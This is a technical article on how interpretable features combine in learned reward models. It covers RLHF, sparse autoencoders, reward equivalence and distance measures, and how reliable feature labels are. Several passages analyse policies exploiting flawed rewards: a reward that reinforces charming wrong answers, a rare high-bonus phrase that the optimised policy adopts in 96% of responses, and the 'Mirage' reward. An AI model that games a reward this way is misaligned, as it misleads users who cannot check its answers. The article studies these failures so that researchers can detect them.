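# How Interpretable Features Combine to Form a Learned Reward Model

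## Reward models, features and the gap between them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which estimates how much people would like the response. AI developers use reward models to train chatbots and other language models. People cannot rate every response that a language model produces during training, so they compare a limited number of them. The reward model learns from these comparisons, and its scores then replace human judgement. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the language model being trained is called the policy. The policy learns to produce whatever scores well, including things that nobody meant to encourage.

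Researchers can find features inside a reward model. These are patterns of internal activity that they can describe in words, such as "contains a calculation" or "apologises", and that correlate with higher or lower scores. A list of features does not show how they combine to produce the score. Two reward models can contain the same features, with the same average influence, and still train different behaviour because they combine the features differently.

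### From a language model to a reward model

For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, a language model computes an internal vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. Its last step turns that vector into a score for every token that might come next. To make a reward model, developers take a trained language model and replace that last step with a linear map that has a single output, called the reward head. The model takes the prompt and response as one text followed by an end marker, and its output at the end marker is the reward. The model also produces outputs at earlier tokens, but according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard recipe discards them in both training and use.

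The training data are preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one an annotator preferred. The annotator may be a person or another language model with careful instructions. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a public dataset of about 80,000 such pairs for its reward model.

Training needs a rule that links scores to preferences, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x, it sets the probability that people prefer response y⁺ to response y⁻ at

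Pr(y⁺ over y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A reward difference of 0 gives a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Training then adjusts the network's weights to lower the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

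If the preferred response already leads by 2, the loss is 0.13 and the pair barely moves the scores. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13 and the pair pushes the scores about seven times as hard. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression is the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome.

The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. A reward of 3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the reward of another response to that prompt. The same textbook treats the Bradley-Terry rule as a local approximation to a more complicated process of human feedback, useful mainly because it gives a simple loss.

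### How the score trains a policy

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual objective for the policy:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ).

Here π is the policy and π₀ is the language model it started from. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized. In each round the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The second term keeps the policy from producing whatever strange text happens to score highest.

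Developers can also use the score in simpler ways. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N responses and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. In rejection sampling, the developer also trains the policy on those top responses.

In all of these, the policy gets a score without any reasons for it. If a pleasant tone raises the score, training will favour that tone. Whether it will do so even when the answer is wrong depends on how the reward model combines tone with correctness.

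### The residual stream and the reward head

Most current reward models are transformers, like the language models they are built from. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP) works on each token's vector separately. Each part computes an output from the vector and adds it to the vector instead of overwriting it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream. It is the token's starting vector plus the output of every layer so far, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

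The reward head acts on the residual stream at the final token. If h is that vector, the reward is

r = w · h + c,

where w is a list of weights as long as h and c is a constant. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, makes w the axis for every measurement. Since h is a sum, the reward splits exactly into the constant, one term from the starting vector and one term from each attention and MLP part. (Networks usually rescale h just before the head, and Nadaf treats that step as part of w.) One of the openly available reward models in that work, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, has 32 layers and a vector of 4,096 numbers, so the sum has 64 such parts.

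Although the last step in computing a reward is a sum, the reward need not be a sum of separate considerations. The layers that produce h are nonlinear, and a layer can merge two pieces of information into a third well before the head computes the sum.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in h are poor candidates for features. Rotating the entire residual stream, along with all the weights that act on it, would leave the network's behavior unchanged, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to be more meaningful than any other direction. Neurons inside the MLPs are better candidates, but they too often respond to unrelated things. Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity* describes one neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

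A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each one a direction that overlaps a little with the others. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect in small artificial networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

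Superposition causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two on-or-off features share one dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. A readout that treats positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second fails only when both are on. If each feature is on 5% of the time, this readout recovers about 95% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout never recovers more than 50%, however rare the features are. A reward head is a linear readout, so interference passes into the score. Any feature whose direction lies partly along w changes the reward when it is active.

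Researchers mostly recover features from superposition with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder and decoder are

z = ReLU( E(h − b) + a ) and ĥ = Dz + b.

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, E and D are learned matrices, and a and b are learned offsets. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of z is how strongly that feature is active. In the classical version, training minimises

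loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ|zᵢ|.

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, so that most entries of z end up at zero. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that the second term also pulls every active entry towards zero, so the SAE underestimates the strength of features. The TopK variant avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries, though some features then drop out of the top k and are no longer trained. Another variant, JumpReLU, zeroes everything below a threshold and leaves the rest unchanged. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes JumpReLU and a relative of TopK as the state of the art.

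Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into a dictionary of more than 4,000 features. Zhang and colleagues used 16 times as many features as the vector has dimensions, which gives 65,536 features for a 4,096-dimensional vector, with at most 192 active at once. The SAE finds a direction for each feature but doesn't name it, so a person or a language model has to read the texts on which the feature is active and write a description. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o, which described feature 60427, for example, as related to ethical considerations.

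The reconstruction ĥ is never perfect. The reward head also acts on the error, h − ĥ, so part of each score, the unexplained remainder, doesn't come from any feature in the dictionary.

### Two rewards with the same features

Suppose all of this has gone well, and a researcher has found exactly two features that matter. C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. P is 1 if the answer is polite and 0 if it is curt. Now take two possible reward models:

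Reward A = 1.5C + 0.5P

Reward B = C + CP

| Answer | C | P | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and curt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and polite | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Correct and curt | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Correct and polite | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Under A, making an answer correct always adds 1.5 and making it polite always adds 0.5. Under B, correctness adds 1 to a curt answer and 2 to a polite one, while politeness adds nothing to a wrong answer and 1 to a correct one. If the four cases are equally common, B's effects average 1.5 for correctness and 0.5 for politeness, the same as A's. A straight-line formula fitted to B over these cases is A minus 0.25, and it accounts for 91% of the variation in B, which many people would call a good fit.

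But only A gives points for politeness in a wrong answer. The best possible policy under the objective above multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If β = 0.5 and the starting model produces all four kinds of answer equally often, the share of answers that are both correct and polite rises from 25% to 70% under A and 85% under B. Of the wrong answers that remain, 73% are polite under A, compared with 50% under B and before training.

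This difference hardly matters on easy questions, because few wrong answers remain. When the policy cannot get a question right, the training signal depends entirely on how the reward scores wrong answers. Reward A continues to reinforce a charming tone in those answers, while reward B gives no training signal about tone. Charming wrong answers are probably worse than plain ones for a user who cannot check them.

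### What "explaining the reward" has to settle

A typical feature list would not distinguish A from B. *SAFER* (2025), a method for finding safety features in reward models, selects the SAE features whose activity differs most between chosen and rejected responses. It then asks GPT-4o to rate each feature's relevance to safety and keeps those with the top rating. A similar measure can be computed for the toy example, using random pairs of answers and Bradley-Terry labels. Correctness averages 0.31 higher in the chosen answer under either reward. Politeness averages 0.099 higher under A and 0.095 higher under B, a difference too small to notice in real data.

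Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, named this gap as a limitation of their own work, which identified features involved in feedback "but not how those features relate to one another". "Explaining the reward" turns out to contain several questions, and an answer to one can leave the others open:

- Which features matter to the reward?
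- With what sign does each one act, up or down?
- With what weight?
- In what combination: do they simply add up, or does the effect of one depend on another?
- How does the network compute that combination?
- On which inputs does the answer hold?

The first two questions have the same answers for A and B. The question of weight is harder to answer because politeness has no single weight in B. Its weight is 1 in correct answers and 0 in wrong ones. This dependence is an interaction, and there are formal measures for it.

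Different mechanisms can produce the same four rewards. In one network, a neuron could compute ReLU(C + P − 1), which is 1 only when the answer is both correct and polite, and the reward head could add that to C. In another, a neuron could compute ReLU(C − P), which is 1 only when the answer is correct and curt, and the head could subtract that from 2C. Both networks produce reward B exactly, and in both the head only takes a weighted sum. A researcher would find a bonus for "correct and polite" in the first network and a penalty for "correct and curt" in the second. The networks also give different rewards outside the table. If C and P can take values between 0 and 1, a half-correct, half-polite answer scores 0.5 in the first network and 1 in the second.

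Even the average effects can depend on the choice of inputs. If nine answers in ten are correct, the average effect of politeness under B rises from 0.5 to 0.9, while under A it stays at 0.5. Under both rewards, a correct, curt answer beats a wrong, polite one by 1, and a correct, polite answer beats a wrong, curt one by 2. If the two responses in every preference pair differ in both correctness and politeness, A and B therefore assign the same probability to every preference, and the data cannot be used to distinguish them.

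## Deciding which reward is to be explained

Rewards A and B were formulas written down in advance. With a real system, a researcher first has to decide which function to explain, which differences between functions to ignore, and which texts the explanation must cover. Each decision can change which features seem important, so it is safer to make them before looking at any features.

### A reward model, a policy or observed behaviour

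A separate reward model is the easiest case to study because it scores any text and its reward head gives a fixed direction along which to measure contributions.

Many developers never train one. They use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and train the policy on preference pairs directly. The method starts from the formula for the best policy under the RLHF objective:

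π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the rescaling factor for prompt x. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would require summing over every possible response. But Z(x) is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels from the reward difference. DPO therefore puts the first term, β log(π/π₀), into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy as though it were the reward model. This term is the policy's implicit reward. It is positive for responses that training has made more probable and negative for those it has made less probable.

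With reward A and β = 0.5, for example, the best policy raises the share of correct, polite answers from 25% to 70%, so their implicit reward is 0.5 · log(0.70/0.25), or about 0.51. The four implicit rewards are −1.49, −0.99, 0.01 and 0.51. These are A's values minus 1.49, so the differences between them are the same as in A.

An implicit reward depends on how tuning changed the relative probabilities of responses, so it can rank them differently from the tuned policy. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) writes the preference probability as σ(β(δ − δ₀)), where δ is the gap in log-probability between two responses under the tuned policy and δ₀ is the gap under the starting model. Suppose the starting model made one response nine times as probable as another, and the tuned policy makes it only three times as probable. The implicit reward favours the second response, although the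 tuned policy is still more likely to produce the first.

The implicit reward can be decomposed exactly by token. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so the log-ratio is a sum of one term per token, as *Se-DPO* (2026) notes. But a feature such as "polite" may be spread over many tokens. There is also no single reward head to project features onto, because the score compares the outputs of two language models.

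Implicit and explicit rewards need separate explanations. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that implicit reward models tended to generalise worse than explicit ones, especially to unfamiliar inputs, even with the same data, loss and language model. The main cause was their heavier reliance on superficial token-level cues. Some policies may have no usable implicit reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) treats the log-ratio as a reward only if it is bounded, a condition that can fail when the policy collapses or drifts far from its training data. Methods such as SimPO, which train without using the starting model as a reference, do not guarantee this bound.

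A third option is to infer a reward from behaviour. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) trained an expert player to rescue people from a burning building in a simple grid game, recorded 1,000 of its games, and fitted a reward under which that play would make sense. IR3, covered later with feature contributions, reconstructs a reward from a language model's behaviour. With this option, the explanation describes the fitted reward, which may differ from the one that produced the behaviour.

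### Which differences between rewards to ignore

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, f(x). Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and have the same best policy under the RLHF objective. This creates a problem for any feature that describes the prompt, since it can change the reward without changing the predicted preferences or the best policy.

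Two reward models can give identical scores except that the second adds 3 points to every response to a medical question. On one medical prompt, the first model might score two responses 1.5 and 0, and the second would then score them 4.5 and 3. Both models would predict that people prefer the first response 82% of the time, but a decomposition of the second model would still list "medical topic" as contributing 3 points. If half the prompts are medical and the rest of the score varies independently with a variance of 0.75, the topic accounts for 75% of the variance in the second model's scores but none of the variance in its reward differences between responses to the same prompt.

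The 3 points are in the second network, and ablating the topic feature may well lower the scores. But they are not a preference that the model learned from the data, and another training run could produce a different number. The data can, however, show how a topic changes the weight of other features. If correctness adds 2 points on medical questions and 1 point elsewhere, the model predicts that, all else equal, people will prefer the correct response 88% of the time on medical questions and 73% elsewhere, and preference pairs can confirm or refute that.

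How much can safely be ignored depends on what the reward is for:

| Use of the reward | Changes that make no difference |
|---|---|
| Predicting preferences with Bradley-Terry | Adding any function of the prompt |
| Training a policy with a fixed β | Adding any function of the prompt |
| Best-of-N sampling | Anything that keeps the order of responses within each prompt |
| Filtering a pool of responses to many prompts | Anything that keeps the order of the whole pool |

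The last row matters in practice. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts. The share was 0.34 to 0.64 for six open reward models, but about zero for human ratings of the same responses. On another dataset, where human ratings did vary by prompt, the models were used to pick the best 30% of a mixed pool. Subtracting each prompt's average score lowered the mean helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, even though it changed no ranking within a prompt. Three of the six models had also learned from numerical ratings, and a loss on ratings does constrain the prompt's average. An explanation of a model used to filter data should therefore include the prompt's contribution.

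Tasks with several steps leave more freedom. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. Potential shaping picks any function Φ of the state and replaces R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount on future rewards. Over a whole episode the added terms cancel, apart from those for the first and last states. Suppose a three-step task pays 0, 0 and 1, with γ = 1. If Φ is 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 0 at the four successive states, the shaped rewards are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The total is still 1 and the best policy is the same, but a reader of the second list would think that the first step mattered most. The same caution applies to rewards for individual tokens, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

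In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what each kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward, even with unlimited data. Demonstrations by an optimal agent leave the most undetermined, since any reward that makes the same actions optimal fits them. Noisy comparisons of whole episodes fix the reward up to potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, plus arbitrary values for events that can never occur. Comparisons without noise are less informative, because someone who always chooses the better option reveals only how the options rank. If people instead choose the better option 73% of the time in one pair and 88% in another, the percentages show how large the difference in reward is in each pair. Inferring these sizes depends on people making errors in just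 the way the model assumes, which they probably don't.

They test whether this ambiguity matters by asking if all the rewards that fit the data give the same result in the intended use. The results may differ if the environment changes. The theorems also cover S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. If the probabilities of those outcomes later change, rewards that used to be equivalent can make different actions optimal. This risk is small when a model writes a single response, because the token it chooses determines the next state, but it is larger in a conversation, because the user's replies are uncertain.

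### Measuring distance and simplifying the reward

A proposed explanation, such as a weighted sum of named features, is itself a reward function, so checking its accuracy means measuring how far apart two reward functions are. Subtracting one from the other is a poor way to do this. If a reward function's values are all close to zero, it is almost identical numerically to its negative, yet the two rank policies in opposite orders.

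Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed a distance called EPIC in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. EPIC converts each reward to a standard form that removes potential shaping, computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, and takes √((1 − ρ)/2) as the distance. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and at most 1. It also gives an upper bound on how much an agent loses by optimising one reward instead of the other, though the bound is loose if the agent visits states that are rare in the chosen set.

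For a model that scores whole responses, the natural equivalent of the first step is to subtract each prompt's average score from the scores of its responses. On the four equally common answers, A and B have a correlation of 0.95 and a distance of 0.15. Whether 0.15 is small depends on whether the tone of wrong answers matters.

According to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), EPIC's standard form requires scores for transitions outside the training data, where a learned reward can be inaccurate. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) objected to EPIC's guarantee and proposed a family of distances that removes S′-redistribution as well as shaping. These distances are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. They bound the worst possible loss from both sides, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for that loss to be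 small. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. STARC distances are harder to estimate from samples. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance was about 0.9 instead of 0 for two equivalent rewards and 1.7 for a reward and its exact opposite, so the estimates ranked the pairs correctly but were not usable as absolute distances.

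Jenner and Gleave (2022) use equivalence for a different purpose in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*. They search among equivalent rewards for the one that is easiest to read, then interpret that one. Their program adjusts the potential Φ to make the rewards either mostly close to zero or smooth over time. In a 10-by-10 grid where the agent earns 1 point at a goal, they disguised the reward with several kinds of shaping, and the method recovered something close to the original each time. Rewards learned from preferences or demonstrations in the same grid stayed noisy, which suggests that they contained real errors and were not just shaped versions of the true reward. Jenner and Gleave warn that equivalent rewards can be easier or harder to optimise, so a training algorithm may produce different policies from them.

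For a reward model trained on pairs, the simplest version of this idea is to subtract each prompt's average from both the scores and the features before computing contributions.

### Ordinary responses and optimised ones

An explanation should also state which inputs it covers. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict the reward in a grid game that pays 1 point when the agent covers a goal block. The network's predictions matched the true reward on ordinary play, but it had learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 otherwise. When they removed the goal from the picture, the output was close to 1. "The agent has reached the goal" would therefore have been an accurate explanation of the output on ordinary inputs, but not on inputs with no goal. The wrong rule was not always harmful. In a version of the game with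 two goals, the network's outputs changed a great deal, but policies trained on them did about as well as policies trained on the true reward.

Gleave and colleagues deliberately designed a harmful reward, "Mirage", which equals the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it gives more reward than the real goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from random play and 0.00005 on expert play. A reward learned from preferences was further away on both, at 0.069 and 0.100. But policies trained on the learned reward had an average return of −5.6, close to the −5.2 of policies trained on the true reward, while policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4. Mirage's distance was large (0.397) only on a mixture of random and expert play, which reached the spot more often.

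The same problem arises with language models. Suppose a phrase appears in one response per thousand and adds 5 points to the reward, while everything else in the score is independent of it and has a variance of 1. The phrase accounts for 2.4% of the variance in ordinary responses, but with β = 0.5, the best policy uses it in 96% of its responses. A researcher can leave the phrase out when explaining how the model ranks typical responses, but not when predicting what training will produce. That prediction calls for responses from policies under optimisation, or at least the highest-scoring responses from a very large sample.

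### Choosing the measures of success

Before starting, a researcher should also write down how well the explanation has to predict the model's scores, and on which responses. Otherwise it is too easy to report whichever measure turned out best. Three measures cover most purposes. All three compare the explanation with the reward model's own scores, because agreement with human labels doesn't measure how well the explanation predicts those scores.

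The share of variance explained in reward differences is

1 − Σ(d − d̂)² / Σd²,

where d is the model's reward difference for a pair and d̂ is the one that the explanation predicts. Using differences within a prompt keeps the topic from inflating the result. A high share can still hide a rare feature with a large effect, like the phrase above, or an interaction that matters in only a few cases.

Agreement on pairs is the proportion of pairs that the explanation and the model put in the same order. It does not measure the size of differences, and easy pairs can raise it. The natural benchmark is the agreement between two training runs. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that reward models retrained with the same settings disagreed on 15 to 19% of pairs, so an explanation that agrees with a model on 83% of pairs may be no closer to it than a retrained model would be. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski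 also trained models with and without information about each prompt's average rating. The models without it were slightly better at ordering pairs (76.1% against 75.3% at the larger size), but the responses they selected from a mixed pool were rated 0.12 points lower.

Measuring agreement on the highest-scored responses is closer to how developers use rewards. One way is to sample N responses to each prompt and check how often the explanation and the reward model give the same response the highest score. This is noisy because it uses only a few responses per prompt. It also provides little information about agreement on lower-scored responses, which matters for prompts where every available response is bad.

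Reward A would do well on all three as an explanation of reward B. It explains 91% of the variance in B's differences, orders every pair the same way as B except those B scores as ties, and always gives its top score to an answer that is first or tied for first under B. A gets the gap wrong by 0.5 whenever two answers differ only in correctness or only in politeness, but it still orders most of those pairs correctly. The exception is a pair of wrong answers, where A scores the polite one higher and B scores the two equally. A researcher would have to plan in advance to report results on pairs of wrong answers separately to catch this error.

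## Finding features and grading the evidence that they matter

After choosing which reward to explain, a researcher usually picks a layer and a token position, trains an SAE or reuses an existing one, ranks its features by how strongly they are associated with preference, and describes the top ones in words. Different choices at these steps can produce different lists of features for the same reward model.

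### Where in the network to look

Features in the last layer at the final token are closest to the reward, because the reward head acts directly on that vector, but by then the network has done most of the combining, and a feature that means "good answer" explains very little. Earlier layers hold simpler features, which later layers may still change or discard. Nadaf applied the reward head to the residual stream after each layer of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. The score difference between preferred and rejected responses reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network.

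Features for surface properties appear in much earlier layers. Many reward models favour Markdown formatting, such as headings, bold text and bullet points. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for features linked to this formatting and found most of them in layers 1 to 3, although it searched only layers 0 to 9.

Choosing which token positions to use involves a similar trade-off. A feature that is active in the middle of a response may be inactive at the final token, even if it has influenced the vector there. Averaging over all tokens includes the feature but dilutes it, so a feature active on one token in 500 averages 1/500 of its strength on that token. *SAFER* uses the last token of each sentence, usually a punctuation mark, where the network tends to store information about the preceding context.

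### Training or borrowing a dictionary

Training an SAE takes a lot of text and computing time, but free ones already exist for popular language models. Sun and colleagues tested whether SAEs made for Llama-3.1-8B also work on reward models built from it. The SAEs reconstructed the reward models' activations well in layers 0 to 9, but above layer 9 the errors grew by orders of magnitude, presumably because reward training had changed those layers more.

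Even in the good layers, replacing the activity with its reconstruction changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points. Some of this error may cancel between two responses to the same prompt. If it doesn't, a shift of 1 point would move a predicted preference from 50% to 73%, so the error can be as large as the effects the researcher wants to explain.

The alternative is to train on the reward model's own activity. *SAFER* does this in two stages, first on 100 million tokens of general text and then on sentence endings from safety-related preference pairs, because the safety text alone is too little to train on.

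An SAE can reconstruct its inputs well without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much rarer than others. They trained four kinds of SAE on these vectors, and all four explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the TopK variant recovered 43%. The SAEs found mostly the common features. This is a problem for predicting what a policy will exploit, because such a dictionary would miss a rare phrase with a large bonus.

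### The same network, different features

SAE training starts from random weights, and different random seeds give different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared between runs. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than older SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty.

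Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, a much smaller model, and counted how often each feature reappeared across runs. They treated two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared nearly every time, but a smaller group almost never did.

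The unstable features were mostly rare triggers such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The unstable features also occupied much the same region of the space in every run, so the SAEs seem to have divided up the same information in different ways. But none of this involved a reward, and a reward model could give a lot of weight to a rare surface pattern that hardly affects next-word prediction.

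The simplest safeguard is to train several dictionaries and keep the features that recur. This removes features that appear only because of the random seed, but it cannot settle how finely to divide a concept. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones, so "apologises" might become "apologises in a refusal" and "apologises for a mistake". *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) works through the case in which the narrower features keep the old direction and each is active on a different share of the inputs. Together, they make the same contribution to the vector as the broad feature did.

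Absorption, which can occur when one feature implies another, causes more trouble. For example, "thanks the user" might imply "polite". Suppose politeness adds 0.5 to the reward and thanking adds another 0.25. A faithful dictionary has a feature for each. A dictionary with absorption has a "polite" feature that does not activate when the response thanks the user, and a "thanks" feature whose direction includes politeness, so it contributes 0.75. Both dictionaries reproduce the vectors exactly, but on responses that thank the user, the second uses one active feature instead of two. If the two original directions are perpendicular and equally strong, the classical sparsity penalty on those responses falls from 2 to 1.41, so training favours the misleading dictionary.

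The reward in this example is a plain sum, but the dictionary can make it look as if features interact. A researcher who ablates "polite" in a response that thanks the user will see no change in the reward, and may wrongly conclude that politeness stops mattering once a response says thank you.

To measure absorption, researchers need a concept whose presence they can check, often the first letter of a word. In the standard test, which *Tree SAE* (2026) describes, they train a linear classifier to find the direction for a letter, select the SAE features that best detect that letter, and count the words on which those features fail to respond. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, average absorption rates reach about 0.35 and are higher in larger and sparser dictionaries.

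### Ranking the features

A dictionary may have tens of thousands of features, so a researcher needs some way to choose a few. *SAFER* adds up each feature's activity over all the chosen responses (h⁺) and all the rejected ones (h⁻), and computes

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. C keeps very rare features from getting extreme scores, but it also penalises splitting. With C = 40, a feature with totals of 30 and 10 scores 0.25. If a larger dictionary splits it into four equal parts, with totals of 7.5 and 2.5 each, and C stays the same, every part scores only 0.10. An important concept can drop off the list in this way.

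This score also depends on the annotators' labels, so it describes the preference data at least as much as the reward model. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* finds features of this kind without a reward model. It applies SAEs to general-purpose numerical representations of the responses, and reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets. Comparing each feature with the reward model's own reward differences is a better way to describe the model, particularly on pairs where it disagrees with the annotators.

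In ordinary preference pairs, the better response often differs from the worse one in length, tone, format and accuracy all at once. To isolate format, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 responses in Markdown and then strip out the markup without changing the words. They kept the ten features whose activity differed most strongly and consistently between the two versions. Setting those ten to zero raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models on the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can judge responses without being misled by style. However, matched pairs can reveal only the differences that researchers think to create.

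Another option is to train a probe, a small model that predicts preference from all the features together. A probe can account for overlap between features, but its weights are hard to interpret. If two features are always active together, weights of 1 and 0 predict just as well as 0.5 and 0.5.

Any ranking will place some features near the top by luck. If none of 16,384 features had anything to do with preference, about 819 would pass a significance test at the 5% level. Researchers should therefore select features using one set of pairs and report results from another.

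### Writing labels and testing them

Most researchers have a language model write the feature labels. A second language model can then test a label. In a detection test, it reads the label and some new texts and predicts which texts activate the feature. Zhang and colleagues sorted their labelled features by whether each correlated positively or negatively with human preference.

A feature's score on these tests can change a lot with the sample of texts. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the source of the texts, the random sample, the model that writes the labels and the wording of the labels. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features, on a scale where 1 is perfectly reliable. Detection scores were fairly robust to rewording the label (0.82 and 0.93 for the two language models tested),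 but drawing a new random sample of texts reduced reliability to 0.18 and 0.07. For three of the four tests they studied, the ten best-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. The average score over many features was much steadier, so a good average is weak evidence about the particular features that end up in an explanation.

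One remedy is to make the test harder. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses one language model to write the labels and another to test them, and the test includes texts where the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active. A label such as "medicine" may distinguish texts that activate the feature from random texts, but not from texts about biology.

It also helps to write new text from the label and check that the feature activates. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features, labelled as web development instructions. Text written from that label did not activate the feature, which turned out to concern the programming language Dart. Another feature, labelled as third-person singular verbs, responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Reward research that relies on borrowed labels runs the same risk. *SparseRM*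 (2025) took Neuronpedia's labels for its ten most prominent features on a test of truthfulness, and used the four that concern judging correctness as evidence that the model has an internal mechanism for such judgements.

Some features have no single correct label. *SAGE* (2025) notes that a label written in one pass can miss the second or third meaning of a feature that responds to several unrelated patterns. *DECODE* (2026) adds that different language models often write contradictory labels for the same feature, and that there is no correct answer to check them against.

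### Would something simpler do as well?

A test is informative only if a bad dictionary would fail it. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting values, and compared them with normal SAEs. The restricted SAEs scored slightly lower than the normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts with individual features (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly higher on editing facts in a language model (0.73 against 0.72).

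"Close to random" understates how much the directions could learn. Their cosine similarity with the starting point could fall to 0.8, which leaves room for a component of 0.6 in any direction that training favours, and in a space with thousands of dimensions that allows a lot of learning. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one kind of SAE, and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6 in another. So learned directions do matter, but the usual tests barely distinguish a fully trained dictionary from a severely restricted one.

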